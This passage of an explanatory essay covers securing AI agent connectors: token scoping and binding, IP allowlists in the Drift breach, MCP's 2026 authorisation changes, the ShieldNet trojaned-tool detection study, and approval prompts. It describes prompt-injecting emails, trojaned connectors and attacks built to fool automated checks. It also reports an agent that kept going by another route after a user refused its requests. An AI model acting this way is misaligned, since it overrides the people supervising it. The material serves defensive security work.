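It isn't clear that a vendor assessment would have prevented this incident, because neither side has publicly named the software or the flaws. If the fault was in the vendor's code, a questionnaire would probably have missed it. If Anthropic configured the software badly, the vendor could have passed every check.

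### Are assessments just paperwork?

The accountant Blake Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become "a checkbox exercise", and there is decent evidence for this view. Kaushik defended Delve partly by noting that even its critic acknowledged its AI had automated 70% of a security questionnaire. When a vendor's software fills in the questionnaire, and perhaps a customer's software reads it, the answers may reflect what usually satisfies buyers more than what the vendor actually does. The victims of the Drift breach also included several security companies, which presumably knew how to assess a vendor.

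These cases are all failures, but successes would be very hard to see, because vendors don't announce that a customer's awkward question led them to cancel an old key. LiteLLM invited customers' security teams to use its new report in vendor reviews, so buyers' demands evidently had some influence. This doesn't show that the average questionnaire is worth the time it takes.

Contracts matter because they determine how quickly a customer learns of a breach and who pays for it. The Drift breach gives a rough idea of what a notice clause could achieve. Salesloft revoked its Salesforce tokens on August 20, 2025, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* dates Salesloft's security notification to August 26. A 72-hour clause counted from August 20 would have required notice by August 23. That was probably too late to stop the thefts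 from Salesforce, but it would have given customers three more days to replace the passwords and keys in their stolen support tickets. Some customers may have been warned privately before August 26.

If the contract's notice period starts only when the vendor confirms that it lost a customer's data, a vendor that misunderstands its own breach can stay silent without breaking the contract. Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March but the token theft only in April. A clause requiring notice whenever an intruder might have reached stored tokens would have applied in March, at least for anyone with a contract.

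Contracts are less effective at making the responsible party pay. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor is the one facing class actions over a breach that began with LiteLLM. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so a company that builds on a free library generally cannot make the library's developers pay for a breach.

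Paid vendors often cap their liability for a breach at about a year's fees. If a vendor charges $20,000 a year and a breach costs the customer $500,000, the customer would recover at most 4% of its loss. Raising the cap to five years' fees would increase that to 20%, if the vendor had the money. If attackers steal every customer's tokens from a small connector company at once, the company may owe all of its customers the full capped amount in the same month, so requiring the vendor to carry insurance could protect the customer more than raising the cap.

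## Limits on what a connector can do in use

Technical limits on a connector can reduce the damage even after a vendor's security has failed, provided the company set them up beforehand. A contract may decide who pays for a breach, but it doesn't stop someone who already holds a stolen token.

### Fewer and narrower grants

Requiring an administrator to approve every new OAuth grant would probably have blocked the one that led from Context.ai to Vercel. But employees would have to wait for approval, and they could avoid the wait by giving an agent their saved password.

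The feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once for all staff became an official extension of MCP in July 2026. According to Descope, which sells login software, an employer's identity provider (the service that handles staff logins) controls which agent applications can reach which connectors, and for which users. Employees get access through their existing groups, so a mistake in one group's settings affects everyone in it.

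If a connector has only a narrow scope such as "read mail", the mail provider will refuse a request to send mail, whether it comes from a thief or from an agent misled by a malicious email. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with low-risk scopes and requesting others when a task first needs them. Its November revision added support for this (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Adding scopes only as an agent needs them means more consent screens, and the scopes build up. When an application asks for a new scope, it should request all its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that starts with one scope and gains another every week would have 13 after 12 weeks, even if it used most of them only once, so someone has to reset the grant occasionally.

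A company can set an end date when it creates an account for an integrator or other outsider, so access stops unless someone renews it. An agent that still depends on the integrator's credential may then stop working. An end date also doesn't prevent misuse during the job, which apparently happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Making a stolen token less useful

If an access token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. Longer lifetimes can lead to serious damage. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites the Internet Archive, where attackers in 2024 used tokens that had been valid for 22 months.

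Short-lived access tokens help much less if the thief also has the refresh token, as at Klue. One defence is rotation, in which the authorisation server replaces the refresh token after each use. If the thief and the real application both try to use the same token, the server detects the reuse and can cancel the grant. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires rotation for applications that can't keep a secret, such as many desktop programs, but only recommends short-lived access tokens. Both measures have few drawbacks, though an agent may lose access if a renewal fails.

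A stronger measure is to bind the token to one client. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), this works as follows:

1. The application creates a private key, which it never sends to anyone.
2. The authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. The application signs each request with the private key.
4. The service rejects any request that has the token but no valid signature.

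Mutual TLS does much the same with a certificate that the application presents when it opens the connection. Either method would stop a thief who copied a vendor's tokens but not its keys, but the authorisation server, the service and the vendor all have to support it. Neither would do much against code running inside the vendor's own service, as at Klue, because that code could probably use the key too.

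Resource indicators support MCP's rule that a token for one connector can't be used at another. The application names the connector when it asks for the token, so a hostile connector that receives the token can't use it at another connector. This wouldn't have helped Drift's customers, because the attacker used their Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. Here too, the binding works only if the authorisation server supports it.

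Finally, a company can practise revocation by revoking a real grant, trying the old token, and measuring how long it keeps working. This causes a short outage, but a company that has never tried it may discover during a breach that the step it took to revoke access didn't work.

### Okta and the Drift campaign

An address allowlist lists the network addresses from which a service accepts requests. Vendors' servers usually have fairly fixed addresses, so a company can configure Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's servers.

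Okta, which sells identity software, had restricted the addresses from which its Drift token could be used. The attacker stole that token along with those of other Drift customers. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried the token against Okta's Salesforce data and failed because the request came from an unauthorised address. Cyber Daily contrasts this with Tanium, which sells security and systems management software. The attacker also had Tanium's Drift credentials, and got limited access to its Salesforce data. UpGuard lists other victims, including PagerDuty, the software company JFrog, and Nutanix, which lost data from support cases.

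This is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers, since the vendor, the attacker and the target service were the same. It is good evidence that an allowlist can stop this kind of theft, but weaker evidence of how many victims one would have saved, because that depends on which of the 700 or more had already set one. Okta is also describing its own success and sells related products.

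An allowlist of IP addresses can also be too broad. TechNadu's *Salesloft Breach Exploits OAuth Tokens for Salesforce Data Theft Campaign* reports that the attacker used the anonymity network Tor and cloud hosts, including AWS. Drift also ran on AWS, so a rule that accepted every AWS address might have let the attacker in.

Later in 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, exposing more than 200 organisations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says Okta used Gainsight and was again unharmed. It describes a blocked attempt only for Drift, so the Gainsight case is weaker evidence that restricting connections by IP address works. But both vendors had published their address ranges before the attacks, so other customers could have set the same restriction.

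Okta says restricting access by IP address takes significant effort. To restrict staff logins as well, it had to send all employees' traffic through a private network with fixed exit addresses. Many software vendors don't offer address restrictions, and a connector will break if its vendor moves to new servers before the customer updates the list of allowed addresses.

An allowlist is also less useful when the attacker works from inside the vendor's systems. The suspicious activity that Klue reported came from its own integration service, so an allowlist of Klue's servers would probably have allowed it.

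### What MCP changed in July 2026

The MCP revision of July 28, 2026 made six changes to authorisation. Tabata describes them as clarifications of established OAuth practice, with no fundamentally new concepts.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Issuer check | The application checks which authorisation server sent a reply |
| Bound credentials | The application can't reuse one authorisation server's credentials at another |
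| Application type | An application that registers itself automatically must state whether it is a web or installed program |
| Discovery | The rules for finding a connector's authorisation server are clearer |
| Refresh tokens | Applications have a documented way to request them |
| Added scopes | Applications keep their earlier scopes when they ask for more |

The changes to refresh tokens and added scopes mainly help agents work for longer. The issuer check does more for security. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that a single MCP application may deal with a dozen authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the application send that server a login code issued by a legitimate one. With the check, the application compares the name of the server that sent the code with the name it recorded at the start, and stops if they differ.

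The check depends on authorisation servers including their name in the reply. The Model Context Protocol recommends this but does not require it, though a later revision is expected to. The check also fails if the application originally recorded the wrong name. The Python SDK flaw disclosed in September came from a similar failure to verify login details that a connector supplied.

Model Context Protocol (2026) also starts to move away from automatic registration. Developers will instead publish a description of their application at a web address they control, so an authorisation server can be set to accept only trusted domains. Model Context Protocol (2025) made resource indicators compulsory for applications in June 2025, though they are sometimes credited to the 2026 revision.

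The revision leaves much of the security to whoever builds or runs the system. Authorisation is still optional, and local connectors remain outside the OAuth rules. The core standard also requires neither DPoP nor mutual TLS, so an ordinary MCP token still works for anyone who holds it.

A valid token also doesn't show whether a particular action is sensible, as *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* points out. An agent with permission to send mail could send one message or 4,000. In *SMCP*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed that the protocol itself include policy rules, audit logs and a way for both sides to prove their identity. For now, companies that want these features have to add them themselves.

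### Gateways, isolation and outbound filtering

Companies often add such rules with a gateway, a server that passes tool calls between agents and connectors. It can log each call and refuse some, such as any call to a "delete" tool. Since July, requests to remote connectors must include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can apply simple rules without reading the request body. It still has to read the body to check where an email is going.

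A gateway can also enforce renewed consent by comparing each connector's tool list with the approved copy and hiding new or altered tools until someone approves them. This is safer than waiting for the connector to announce a change, because applications now receive those announcements only if they ask for them. However, someone has to review the changes, and like any comparison of descriptions, this check misses a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same.

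Some calls never reach the gateway. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) warns that agents running inside other companies' software platforms can escape its inspection. A thief with a mailbox token would also bypass it by calling the mail provider directly. A gateway that reads every call also holds a lot of private data, so the company has to protect the gateway as carefully as the connectors.

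Isolation applies to local connectors. The company runs the connector in a sandbox, a restricted environment that might contain one folder and no saved passwords, so hostile code would find little to steal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

Outbound filtering limits which destinations a connector can contact. If the fake exchange helpers on GitHub had been able to contact only the exchanges, they couldn't have fetched their malware from elsewhere. Filtering needs a correct list of destinations for each connector, and it fails when data leaves through a permitted destination. The tampered Postmark connector added a hidden recipient to emails it was supposed to send through Postmark, so a filter that allowed Postmark would have let the copies out.

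### Detecting trojaned tools from network traffic

In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect hostile connectors by their network traffic. The attacker in their study controls the code of a connector that runs on the user's machine. The tool keeps its normal name, description and output, but also does something harmful each time the agent calls it. In one example, a tool returns the correct time while copying the settings of nearby network devices.

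The researchers added 29 kinds of attack to 139 real MCP servers. The resulting dataset had 24,756 trojaned versions of tools and 1,224 harmless ones. They trained a small language model on traffic from 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109. The catch rates below are calculated from the accuracy figures they report.

| Detector | Trojaned tools caught | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
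| ShieldNet | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading traffic | 82.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reading traffic | 80.8% | 28.4% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The two scanners missed nearly everything because they inspect the material this attacker leaves unchanged. The large models raised many false alarms because they misclassified routine messages between machines as an attacker exploring the network. ShieldNet also detected most examples of three kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of its training.

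Its false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests. About 95% of the tools in the test were trojaned, while a real company might have one in 1,000. With a false alarm rate of 2.2% per tool, that company would get about 22 false alarms for every trojaned tool. The false alarm rate per call was 0.8%, which would mean 80 false alarms a day for a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day.

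Live monitoring was less accurate. With its default settings, ShieldNet flagged 2.9% of harmless calls and raised the alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after an attack had finished. With faster settings, it cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but flagged 16.5% of harmless calls. In both cases, an attacker would often have the stolen data before anyone could respond.

ShieldNet also has to decrypt the machine's traffic, including private material. Without decryption, it flagged about 90% of harmless tools. ShieldNet added about 21% to the time of a normal interaction.

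The biggest gap in ShieldNet's coverage is remote connectors, which Yuan and colleagues explicitly exclude. Traffic from a vendor's servers may never cross the customer's machine, so ShieldNet couldn't have detected the theft at Klue. The study also excludes purely local damage, such as deleting files, and delayed attacks, which a patient attacker would probably use.

### One mailbox, with and without limits

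Suppose MailBridge holds tokens for an employee's whole mailbox of 60,000 messages. The grant lets the agent read, send and delete mail and change settings. An attacker copies both the access token and the refresh token. The table adds limits one at a time.

| Limit added | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Read, send and delete everything and set up forwarding, from anywhere, until someone revokes the grant |
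| A separate contracts mailbox, with permission only to read and draft | Read 900 messages and alter drafts, from anywhere, until revocation |
| An allowlist of MailBridge's addresses | The same, but only through MailBridge's servers |
| Tokens bound to MailBridge's key | The same, but only if the attacker can also use the key |
| One-hour access tokens and practised revocation | The same, for at most an hour after revocation |

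An attacker who only copied the tokens can no longer use them. An attacker who controls MailBridge's servers can still read 1.5% of the original mail, and could change the bank details in a draft that the employee then sends. If the mail provider supports neither allowlists nor bound tokens, the smaller mailbox and narrower scopes provide most of the protection.

The table leaves out gateways, sandboxes and approval prompts because a thief who calls the mail provider directly bypasses them. They matter more when a malicious email misleads the agent. The agent's request then comes from the right server with the right key, so the allowlist and the bound token don't block it. The agent could still draft an email that would leak a contract, but someone would have to send it.

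### Usefulness and approval prompts

These limits make the agent less useful. The employee asked it to email a contract, but now it can only prepare a draft. That is a small nuisance for six emails a day, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that answers 200 customers overnight. Allowlists, bound tokens and short lifetimes take work to set up, but the agent can still do everything it could before.

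The usual compromise is to let the agent act but require a person to approve each write action. There is now good evidence that people approve too readily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

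An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace most prompts with that check. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so real users may be somewhat more careful, but they would have to be several times better to match the check.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review agents' code approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Justified trust could explain part of this change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

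Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. A refusal is more reliable if the service would also block the action.

People do pay attention to some approval requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Users are interrupted less often, but a malicious email that the agent reads later could still make it depart from the plan. It therefore makes sense to prompt only for the few actions that are hard to undo. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and six of them send mail outside the company, the employee could review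 six prompts instead of 200, and each could show the recipient and attachment in full.

Automated checks can handle much of the rest, but they aren't reliable enough to work alone. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and 7% of attacks designed to fool it, even after improvements. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which such checks missed some cases where the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Most of this evidence comes from coding, and checks that detect destructive commands may be worse at detecting confidential contracts.

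People also tend to turn off limits that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A company that requires approval for everything may be less protected than one that requires it for six emails a day.
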